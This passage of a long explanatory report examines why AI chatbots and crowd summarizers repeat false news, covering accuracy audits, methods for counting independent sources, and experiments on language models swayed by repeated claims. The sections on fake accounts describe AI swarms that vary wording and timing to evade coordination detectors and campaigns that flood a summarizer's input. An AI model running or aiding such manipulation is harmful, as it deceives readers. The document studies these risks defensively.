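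NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared August 2025 with August 2024. The complete scores, which include July 2025, show a less dramatic increase than the title suggests.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

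Over the year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer, so they debunked more false claims but also repeated more of them. NewsGuard's (2025) broader failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49 to 35 percent. More frequent answering explains only part of the increase in false answers, because the share of answers that repeated the falsehood also rose, from 26 to 35 percent. NewsGuard blames the switch to live web search, which brought in unreliable pages along with current ones.

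The July figures, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), show why one month's result should not be given too much weight. The broader failure rate was 40 percent in June, 25 percent in July and 35 percent in August. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result a lot. Israel and Iran were at war in June, and NewsGuard (2025) thought that repetition and virality had drowned out the little reliable information available. Testing that explanation would require controlled experiments. The scores for single chatbots are even less reliable. The Decoder lists Claude at 10 percent in August 2025 and Inflection's Pi at 57 percent, or three and 17 answers out of 30.

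More recent figures are scarce. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at just over 28 percent. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* (2026) reported that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53 percent of false claims related to China, but that figure covers different chatbots and claims, so it doesn't continue the series.

Some of the failures NewsGuard found do come from posts. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder notes that Perplexity cited social media posts as credible sources for the story. Copilot had stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*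 reports that in 2024 the network published 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. When a system looks up one of those claims, the crowd it finds is like the single post and its copies in the bridge example, but on a much larger scale.

Critics have complained that a third of NewsGuard's prompts are designed to elicit a false answer. NewsGuard replies that people use chatbots that way. This is a good reason to include such prompts in a test of chatbots, but nobody types a leading question into a crowd summary. The closest equivalent to a leading question would be a coordinated group flooding the system's input with posts.

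The NPR test, also with NewsGuard, left out the malicious prompts and added a comparison with ordinary search. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, while NPR collected links and AI summaries from search engines. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyze the premise or the sourcing accurately somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions muddled and counted them as failures.

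The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The summaries above search results did so more than half the time overall, but Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR then counted only the worst failures, answers that didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and compared how often they occurred with how often every relevant link on a search page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed this way less often than the links did, and the AI summaries more often.

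The result for summaries is more relevant here because a search summary, like a paragraph on X, is short and appears whether or not the reader wanted it. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, so its poor record rests on at most 14 answers. Google disputed the grading, arguing that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with it.

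### Asking about the news in general

The study by the EBU and BBC based its 30 core questions on what audiences ask, including how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar and whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists from those broadcasters graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers and a problem of some kind in 81 percent.

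EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced that assistants misrepresent news 45 percent of the time, which is more than the study supports, because the 45 percent could include entirely accurate answers that gave no sources. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had serious problems with accuracy. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for each of the others.

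Two features of the design skew the results in uncertain directions. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most people wouldn't add. The journalists were also grading how the assistants had used their own employers' reporting, so they knew the subject well but had a stake in the result.

Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar death toll, 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and 9 percent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or that required attributing claims and opinions to the right people. Most topics that trend on X fit at least one of those descriptions.

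The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in that round to 37 percent in the later one. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) covered its appeal for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. The assistants have gone through several generations since the tests, so the 45 percent figure applies to older versions.

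A newer study found much better results. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford turned each day's BBC stories into multiple-choice questions and put 2,100 of them to six chatbots over two weeks. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best systems got about 95 percent right. More than 70 percent of the wrong answers came from failing to find a relevant page or from relying on a page about something slightly different. When models found the correct article, they almost always extracted the correct answer.

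Scores fell sharply when the researchers added one false detail to a question, to 70 percent for Grok 4 and 19 percent for GPT-5. Models that noticed the false detail didn't always answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered correctly only 55 percent of the time. Grok 4 noticed fewer of them but answered correctly more often, because its search often found the right facts anyway.

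### From an audit to an error rate

Grok 4 answered 95 percent of Stanford's ordinary questions correctly, and Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries on Full Fact's list. These results are compatible because Full Fact asked about things it already knew to be false or misleading, while Stanford drew its ordinary questions from published BBC reporting. Neither set of questions is representative of what people read in a day.

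If a share *r* of topics involves a falsehood in circulation, and a system fails on a fraction *f* of those topics and a fraction *e* of the others, its overall error rate is *rf* + (1 − *r*)*e*. Audits of known falsehoods, such as NewsGuard's, estimate *f*. Take *f* as 25 percent, roughly what NPR found for chatbots, and *e* as 5 percent, as for Stanford's best systems. If one topic in a hundred involves a falsehood, the overall rate is 5.2 percent, and the audits are almost no help in estimating it. If half of them do, the rate is 15 percent, and most of the errors are on those topics. Nobody has published a good estimate of *r* for the topics that trend on X, and it must be much higher in the hour after an attack than on an ordinary day.

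The definition of an error can matter as much as the choice of questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90 percent failed once Forum AI included bias and source selection. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR describes, counted individual claims and found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. That rate measures faithfulness to the cited sources, and some of the unsupported claims may well have been true.

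Lists of incidents can't provide an error rate either, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Iran headline is based only on Mashable's report. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation by Mistaking Jokes for Real News*, an entry in a similar catalog, has a description that an AI system wrote from press coverage. Reporters wrote about the bricks because the story was absurd and Thompson was famous. Summaries that credit "X users" with an opinion that three of them hold, as the Nebius story may have done, are probably far more common, but people rarely take screenshots of them. Even with a complete list of errors, calculating a rate would require the number of summaries that Grok writes, which X doesn't publish.

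All of these audits also tested systems that answer questions, mostly from web pages. To measure an error rate for crowd summaries, someone would have to compare a random sample of published stories with their posts and with what happened. An outside researcher could start with the stories and post numbers in X's developer interface.

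## Finding how many independent sources stand behind a claim

Several of those failures, including the missile headline, probably began with a miscount of sources. The count should include only independent sources, those whose claims don't derive from another source already counted. Making this count takes seven steps, and researchers have measured how often the tools for some of these steps fail.

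### From a thousand posts to a few sources

The first step is to state the claim precisely enough that an observation could settle it. Otherwise, the system will count people who agree about very little as sources for the same claim. For example, "the bridge has collapsed", "part of the bridge has come down" and "something is wrong with the bridge" are different claims, and someone who saw a cracked railing is a witness only to the last.

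The next step is to group the posts by claim. A common method turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) linked any two posts whose similarity passed a threshold, and treated each connected set as one claim. A long chain of links can join posts that say different things, because each post only has to resemble the next one in the chain. The method in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) is more careful. It uses embeddings only to find candidate matches, then has a language model remove the false ones.

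Matching still fails often. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) reports tests of a system that matches posts with published fact-checks. The system missed the relevant fact-check for about 25 percent of posts with the best models and 48.6 percent with the worst. Grouping posts about one bridge on one afternoon should be easier than searching a multilingual archive, and newer models are probably better at both.

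Grouping will put "the bridge has collapsed" together with "the bridge has not collapsed", since they concern the same claim and share most of their words. The system then marks each post as supporting, denying, questioning or merely commenting. Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCRum-9* on 7,516 replies to rumors on X in nine languages. The best model scored 0.527 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.626 when the researchers also accepted the annotators' second choices. They tested only small models, so a current large one would probably do better. But the annotators often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.49 out of 1, so some replies may have no single right label.

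An AI system has to remove jokes and satire before it counts sources, as Grok's story about the bricks showed. In iSarcasmEval, a 2022 competition in which people had labeled their own posts, the best system scored about 0.6 out of 1 at detecting sarcasm in English. The replies can help when the post alone gives no clue, because people tend to joke back.

The system then collapses copies. The 699 exact copies of the bridge post are easy to remove, but edited copies and paraphrases are harder. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this on news articles. Their first detector links articles that share enough five-word sequences. It caught 92 percent of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, by cutting the credit, the first line and the ending, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had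 reworded.

Their second detector mostly ignores wording and compares names, places, dates, numbers and quotations. If less than 40 percent of this material in the later article is new, it treats the article as a copy. It caught 81 to 91 percent of the AI rewrites, and 74 percent when the model had also invented details to make the copy look like original reporting. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent articles, but it caught only 11 of 63 pairs in which real articles drew on the same source, such as an agency story or an interview. Journalists who rewrite a story usually add names and figures of their own, which can push the share of new material above the cutoff.

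These rates may not hold for posts, which are much shorter. A real witness who writes "the bridge is down" gives no new names or numbers, so the second detector would flag the post as a copy. Missed copies also inflate the count. If a detector caught 91 percent of the 180 paraphrases of the bridge post, it would miss 16, and the system would count 17 sources for the collapse instead of one.

Shared mistakes are a good way to catch copies that the detectors miss. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) compares this to how teachers catch cheating on a multiple-choice quiz. Two students with the same right answers may both have studied, but the same wrong answers look suspicious. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turned the idea into formulas. Suppose that two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, that every question has ten possible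 wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80 percent of its answers. By their formulas, a shared right answer is 1.2 times as likely if one source copied the other as if they were independent, while a shared wrong answer is 40 times as likely.

In the first hour, nobody knows which details are wrong, but an odd detail can reveal copying nearly as well as a known error. If the original post misspelled the name of the bridge and 150 of the paraphrases have the same misspelling, they almost certainly came from it. The method is weakest when people copy a source with no mistakes, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out, though such copying does less harm.

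The system can look for the earliest post and follow any link in it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) describes the available signals: links and quotations show who relied on whom, dates show which post came first, and similar text suggests copying where no link survives. Any of these can be missing or wrong. A screenshot has no link, and the earliest post in the system's input may be a copy of a deleted one. But sometimes a claim can be traced to its source in a few steps. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, traced the invented name of the Bondi Beach rescuer to a single new website.

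Language models vary widely in how well they handle this step. Jiao and colleagues gave 12 models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. All five pages in a set repeated the same fact, and all ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the fact as established in 29 to 96 of 100 cases, while the other five did so in 5 or fewer.

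Some of those five were reacting to how unsure the original page sounded. In another test, the researchers gave every page the same neutral tone, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 then treated one shared origin very differently from two independent ones. An AI system summarizing a crowd will often face this harder version of the problem, because people who start false rumors rarely admit to guessing.

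A model can also trace a claim correctly and then fail to use the result in its answer. Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognized 97 of 100 weak origins when asked directly, but presented 76 of the 100 claims as established when it had to answer from its own written notes on the pages. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the notes as a separate label reduced the number presented as established to three. A crowd summarizer should therefore store its count of independent sources in a separate field, which the format of X's stories lacks.

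The remaining step is to ask what each source could have seen. The eight people who heard a loud noise near the bridge can confirm only the noise. The two photographers could see the bridge, but their pictures help only if they were taken after the noise, which the weather, light or traffic in them may confirm. The officials who closed the bridge presumably sent someone to look. Reporters who quote those officials add no new evidence, so the five posts about the closure may amount to one source. We still don't know what the author of the first post saw.

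This step matters most, and it depends more on judgment than on any standard tool. Tracing a thousand posts to their sources has left one claim of a collapse and two pictures that contradict it.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than one person. Suppose 11 people each judge a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of about 75 percent. This is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 11, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11. The probability approaches 100 percent as more such judges are added.

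The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. People who heard a bang and are guessing about a bridge could easily be right less than half the time.

The theorem doesn't hold when judges copy one another, even if they are all fairly competent. If five of the 11 copy the first judge, those six votes always form a majority, however the five who judge independently vote. The group is then right 60 percent of the time, as often as the first judge alone.

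People can all make the same mistake without copying each other. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually all see the same evidence. If it is misleading, a thousand careful jurors can all be wrong, so the chance of a correct verdict can't rise above the chance that the evidence points the right way. Likewise, ten thousand people who watch the same blurry video of a bridge can all be wrong about what it shows.

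Agreement among partly independent sources is stronger evidence than agreement among exact copies, but weaker than agreement among fully independent sources. Suppose that *n* estimates have equally large random errors with variance *s*², and that any two of the errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average, which measures how much the average would vary if the estimates were made again, is (*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the effective sample size.

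For 880 posts with a correlation *r* of 0.95, the effective sample size is about 1.05. Even if *r* is only 0.1, it is under ten. Adding more posts can never raise it above 1/*r*.

The effective sample size measures variance, so a result of 1.05 doesn't mean that one person saw the bridge fall. The formula gives the same result if the first poster made the story up. It also assumes that every pair of posts is equally correlated, but in a real crowd some posts are exact copies and others come from people who have never seen each other's posts.

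The formula is also only approximate for yes-or-no claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact answers for a model in which one source produces three imperfect reports, each right 65 percent of the time. When all three agree, they are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6, while the formula gives 1.88 and 1.36. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) notes that the formula can't be applied directly when the correlation is unknown. Nobody measured the 0.95 used for the bridge. The formula is useful for showing how quickly a large number of posts shrinks when the posts are correlated.

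### How much each post should change the odds

Bayes' rule weighs posts for and against a claim. It starts with the odds that the claim is true before any post appears, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that after a loud noise near a bridge, the odds of a collapse are 1 to 99, and that a post reporting a collapse is four times as likely to appear if the bridge has fallen as if it is standing. People often misreport loud noises, so four seems reasonable for a stranger's post.

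| Evidence | Odds of a collapse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No posts yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One post | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| One post and 879 copies | Barely above 4 to 99 | About 4% |
| Two independent posts | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| Seven copies, wrongly treated as independent | 16,384 to 99 | 99.4% |

The copies add almost nothing because people would have made them whether or not the bridge had fallen. They would matter if the people who made them had checked first. David Coady holds that circulation is itself some evidence, which would mean that each copy has a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. If that ratio were 1.001 and the 879 copies were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the bridge fell by 2.4. But whether someone reposts a claim depends heavily on seeing that others have, so the copies contribute less than that.

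The last row shows why a system has to trace sources first. If it mistakes just seven copies for separate witnesses, it becomes almost certain of a false claim, and hundreds of copies are available.

The photographs are evidence against a collapse. Suppose a picture of the bridge standing is 20 times as likely to appear if the bridge is standing as if it has fallen, allowing for people who post old pictures. After the first post about a collapse, one photograph changes the odds of a collapse from 4:99 to 4:1,980, a probability of 0.2 percent. A second photograph from someone else lowers it to 0.01 percent. If both pictures turn out to be from last summer, they are not evidence about the collapse, and the probability returns to 4 percent. Spending an hour dating the two photographs is therefore far more useful than spending it counting reposts.

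### What crowds do with rumors

People on social media see what others have posted before they decide what to post. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can mislead a crowd of sensible people, through what they called an informational cascade. In their model, people choose one at a time between two options. Each has a private clue and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the others' clues. Once the first two people make the same choice, the third does best to follow them, even if the third person's clue favors the other option. So does everyone after that, and their choices add no new information.

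If each private clue is right 60 percent of the time and undecided people flip a coin, a cascade in the model leads a crowd of a million to the right answer about 63 percent of the time. The majority of 11 people who couldn't see one another's choices would be right 75 percent of the time. Cascades are fragile because everyone is following the evidence of the first few people, so new evidence as simple as a clear photograph can end one.

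In a 2011 experiment on social influence, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland, and let some of them see other people's answers before they answered again. Those students' estimates moved closer together without getting more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. An outsider would probably have taken their agreement as a sign that they were right.

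*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) uses a mathematical model to show that social influence can improve a group's judgment if its more accurate members have more influence, and worsen it if they have less. On social networks, posts gain influence by being shared, which may have little to do with their accuracy.

In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study of about 126,000 chains of tweets and retweets from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that fact-checking organizations had ruled on. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts didn't change the result. For contested claims, then, fast spread is no sign of truth. The study doesn't show that falsehoods spread faster than true news in general, because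 fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful and important.

In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) studied what people said about rumors before anyone knew whether they were true. They collected Twitter conversations about nine events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash, for the PHEME project. Of the 330 rumor threads they studied closely, 159 were true, 68 were false, and 103 remained unresolved. Among the rumors for which the team's journalists could find a tweet that settled the question, the median true rumor took about two hours to resolve and the median false one took over 14 hours.

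While a rumor was unverified, people tended to support it whether it later proved true or false. Posts supporting an unverified rumor attracted the most retweets, and denials attracted the fewest. True rumors got slightly more support than false ones, but not enough to tell them apart. The exact size of the gap is unclear because the paper defines its support ratio as a share of posts, which can't be negative, but reports a negative median in one case.

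Other signs that a reader might trust were no better at separating true rumors from false ones. Before the truth came out, a median of 89 percent of posts taking a position on false rumors offered some kind of evidence, such as a link or a picture, compared with 85 percent for true rumors. Accounts that had far more followers than accounts they followed were mostly news organizations, and they were more likely to support rumors, whether true or false.

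Almost half of the PHEME threads were true, but this is weak evidence that the bridge calculation is too skeptical. The 330 threads came from only 140 stories, so a true story with ten threads counts ten times. The threads also began with widely shared tweets, many about details of disasters already under way. If widely shared rumors about collapsed bridges were true half the time, the first post should move the odds by a factor of about 100 instead of four. Even then, two good photographs would lower the probability of a collapse from 50 percent to about a quarter of 1 percent.

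### Accounts that fake agreement

So far, the bridge example has assumed that real people copied the post. If one person runs all the accounts, the copies are not even a sign that anyone believes the claim. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the British government, calls the result "illusory consensus", in which amplification makes a fringe or false view look prominent. The review cites a report from the European Union's diplomatic service that AI-enhanced foreign manipulation in Europe grew 259 percent in 2025. Some of that growth may reflect better detection.

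Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat prepared messages, so a system that merges copies will catch many of them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious AI swarms, which are harder to catch. Each account in a swarm keeps its own identity and memory, writes in its own style and adapts to how people respond, while all of them work toward a shared goal with little human supervision. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too much alike, and a swarm can escape notice by varying its wording and timing.

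*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from fake accounts that people still direct, including those that use AI to write their posts. The distinction matters for deciding how alarmed to be, since much of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is a projection, but it matters less for counting sources. If a person or a program coordinates 880 accounts, they are one source, even if each has a different life story and describes the collapse differently. A detector that compares text may count them as hundreds of sources.

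Even the detector that compares names and numbers works only if one text came from another. Metales and colleagues simulated two sources that agreed on a lie in advance and never copied each other. Removing copies made no difference because there were none, and the researchers consider the problem unsolved.

Crowd summaries could make influence campaigns more effective. Schroeder and colleagues note that in 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A campaign aimed at a summarizer would only need to get enough posts into the model's input for the summary to repeat its claim to readers who never saw those posts.

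Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms scan continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination and let outsiders audit the results, though they expect attackers to adapt. A summarizer can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake in large numbers, such as posts from accounts with long histories in the area or consistent pictures from several angles. Like X's filter for new accounts, this would disadvantage some genuine witnesses, so it seems better to show their posts as unconfirmed than to leave them out.

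### When the crowd knew first

Caution has a cost, because the crowd is sometimes ahead of the officials, as it was with the rumor about bin Laden's death.

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat that seven people with links to a local seafood market had SARS. Screenshots spread across Chinese social media. The city's health commission acknowledged a cluster of pneumonia cases the next day but said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. Police reprimanded Li on January 3 for making false statements. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that the disease, now known as Covid-19, was passing from person to person.

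Li's warning would have looked strong to anyone who asked what the doctors behind it could have seen, because they worked in hospitals that were treating the patients. Counting independent sources would not have shown this, because the screenshots led back to only a handful of doctors. A summary also had to be precise about the illness, which wasn't SARS. Li soon told the group that it was a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown. A good summary that week could have said that doctors in Wuhan were warning of a SARS-like illness, that the warnings came from a few people with access to patients, and that officials had confirmed the pneumonia but not its cause.

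## How language models respond to repeated claims

If a system gives a language model all thousand posts about the bridge without first tracing them to their sources, the model's input contains the collapse claim 880 times and only two pictures of the bridge standing. The model may then show repetition bias, a tendency to favor a claim because it appears more often, even when the copies add no evidence.

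In ordinary news, claims that are repeated more often also tend to be better supported, because more people post about a bridge collapse when it really happened. Researchers therefore have to vary either repetition or support while holding the other fixed to find out which one a model responds to.

### Two sources or two copies

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models that anyone can download, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They created 7,440 conflicts about invented people, places and products, so that no model could answer from memory. In one, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and disagree only about her date of birth, and the model has to pick one of the dates.

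The researchers first recorded the probability a model gave to one of the dates when neither table had a source. They then added a source to each table and recorded the probability again. The source preference is the second probability minus the first. For example, if the probability of the 1986 date rises from 50 to 70 percent when its source is a civil registry and the other date's source is a social media user, the source preference for the registry is 20 points. Subtracting removes any bias toward the date itself. The researchers also showed every pair of tables in both orders, because many models strongly favored a particular position.

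Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and the ranking across all models put government first. The models also favored accounts with more followers, which is worrying because people can buy followers.

The researchers then tested three arrangements in which social media users outnumbered a government agency. The table below shows how much each one shifted the models' preferences, compared with one user and one table.

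| How the social media claim appeared | Users named | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

When one user's table was shown twice, all 13 models favored the user over the government, even though the repetition added no source. The models still favored the government when two users were named above a single table, which did add a source. A careful reader would instead give some weight to a second user who agrees and none to a user's repetition. The models were responding mostly to how much text supported each date.

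Source names can matter more in other tasks. Metales and colleagues showed models news reports that made false claims about invented people, then asked whether the claims were true. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Schuster and colleagues also tested, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. It accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet. A somewhat larger model, phi4, accepted 21 percent after one report, 90 percent after three from different outlets and 62 percent after three from the same outlet. Names may have mattered more here because no other claim competed with the false ones, whereas Sarah Kim had two dates of birth. The copies of the bridge post would be persuasive whether or not names matter, because they appear under hundreds of different names.

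Repeating a claim more often doesn't always make a model more likely to accept it. Acceptance fell to 44 percent for Llama and 50 percent for phi4 when the models were given ten identical reports instead of three. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated a single assertion up to 1,000 times in the input of six small models. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and others never.

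Hu and colleagues also proved, under idealized assumptions such as unlimited input, that the effect of repetition must level off. The models they studied process each word using weighted averages over the words before it. Once copies of one sentence dominate those averages, another copy barely changes them. Where the effect levels off depends on the model and the question. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when they had already assigned that wrong answer a fairly high probability. A collapse is a plausible explanation for a loud noise near a bridge, so a few copies of that claim might mislead a model as much as 879 would.

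### Telling models to ignore repetition

To reduce this bias, Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the bias, but only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

The conflicts without repetition were also tested with "Can't be answered" as a third option. This was the best answer, since nothing in the tables showed which date was right. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4 percent, and only two ever gave it more than half. This is a bad sign for summaries, where "reports conflict" is often the most accurate thing to write.

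Retraining worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and kept one of them, the teacher, unchanged. They trained the other, the student, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one prompt in each pair repeated a table. Training minimized this quantity:

*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

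Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt that contains a repeated table as the teacher would if the table appeared only once.

In conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points. After training, the student model's shift was 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2 percent, and the student kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government. In conflicts between governments and social media users, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The student had trained only on newspapers and individuals, so the reduction carried over to new kinds of source.

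These figures also reflect a prompt about credibility, so they don't measure the effect of training alone. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the repeated table would have solved the problem in their simple setting. Real posts are harder to match, as the error rates of copy detectors show, so a model that isn't swayed by repetition would be useful for the copies a detector misses.

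### Paraphrases and real documents

Invented tables allow controlled experiments, but they don't resemble what people write. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other.

To compare repetition with variety, Naphade took a random subset of 200 questions and showed four models only documents that opposed their initial answers. Distinct documents changed 63 to 68 percent of the answers, and paraphrases of a single document changed 70 to 77 percent. These rates are high because nothing in the input supported the initial answer. Across the full dataset, where models saw documents from both sides, only 10 to 22 percent of answers changed. The posts about the bridge, split 880 to seven, are closer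 to the one-sided case.

Distinct documents were more persuasive than paraphrases in lists of one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the list grew. When distinct documents changed an answer, they did so after 1.3 to 1.5 documents on average, while paraphrases took 1.7 to 2.2. Paraphrases may have overtaken them partly because GroupQA has only four or five documents per side for the average question, whereas a model can write as many paraphrases as an experiment needs.

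When the input started with one document from each side, models changed their answers less often, and the effect of additional paraphrases faded sooner. In this setup, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. This is a good reason to make sure the model is given contrary evidence, such as the pictures of the standing bridge, even if they are only two posts in a thousand.

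Document order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong order effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, much weaker ones in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and almost none in models that reason at length before answering.

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26 percent of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would succeed roughly 11 percent of the time. Asking a model which posts shaped its summary is therefore a poor way to find out, and removing posts and rerunning the model is much more reliable.

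Naphade concludes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't correct these biases, but the evidence is weak because the prompt placed the reasoning after the model's answer, where it had little chance to help.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old by late 2026. At the end of October, Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on reports from partly dependent sources. They told the models how often a report was right and exactly how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Both models gave almost exactly the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, got the same information but still counted three pure copies as 2.9 independent reports.

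Strong models can therefore do the arithmetic when someone tells them how the reports depend on one another. Posts don't come with that information, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule that sees only the content of reports can always tell copies from independent agreement.

Models may not use information about whether reports are independent, even when they have it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios with conflicting reports and varied one feature at a time. Changing whether reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, Grok 4.3's by 18 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one.

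GPT-6 Sol always favored the source with the better record of accuracy. That is sensible when sources have records, but most people who post about a bridge have none. GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4, so a designer can't assume that upgrading a model will make it more sensitive to shared sources.

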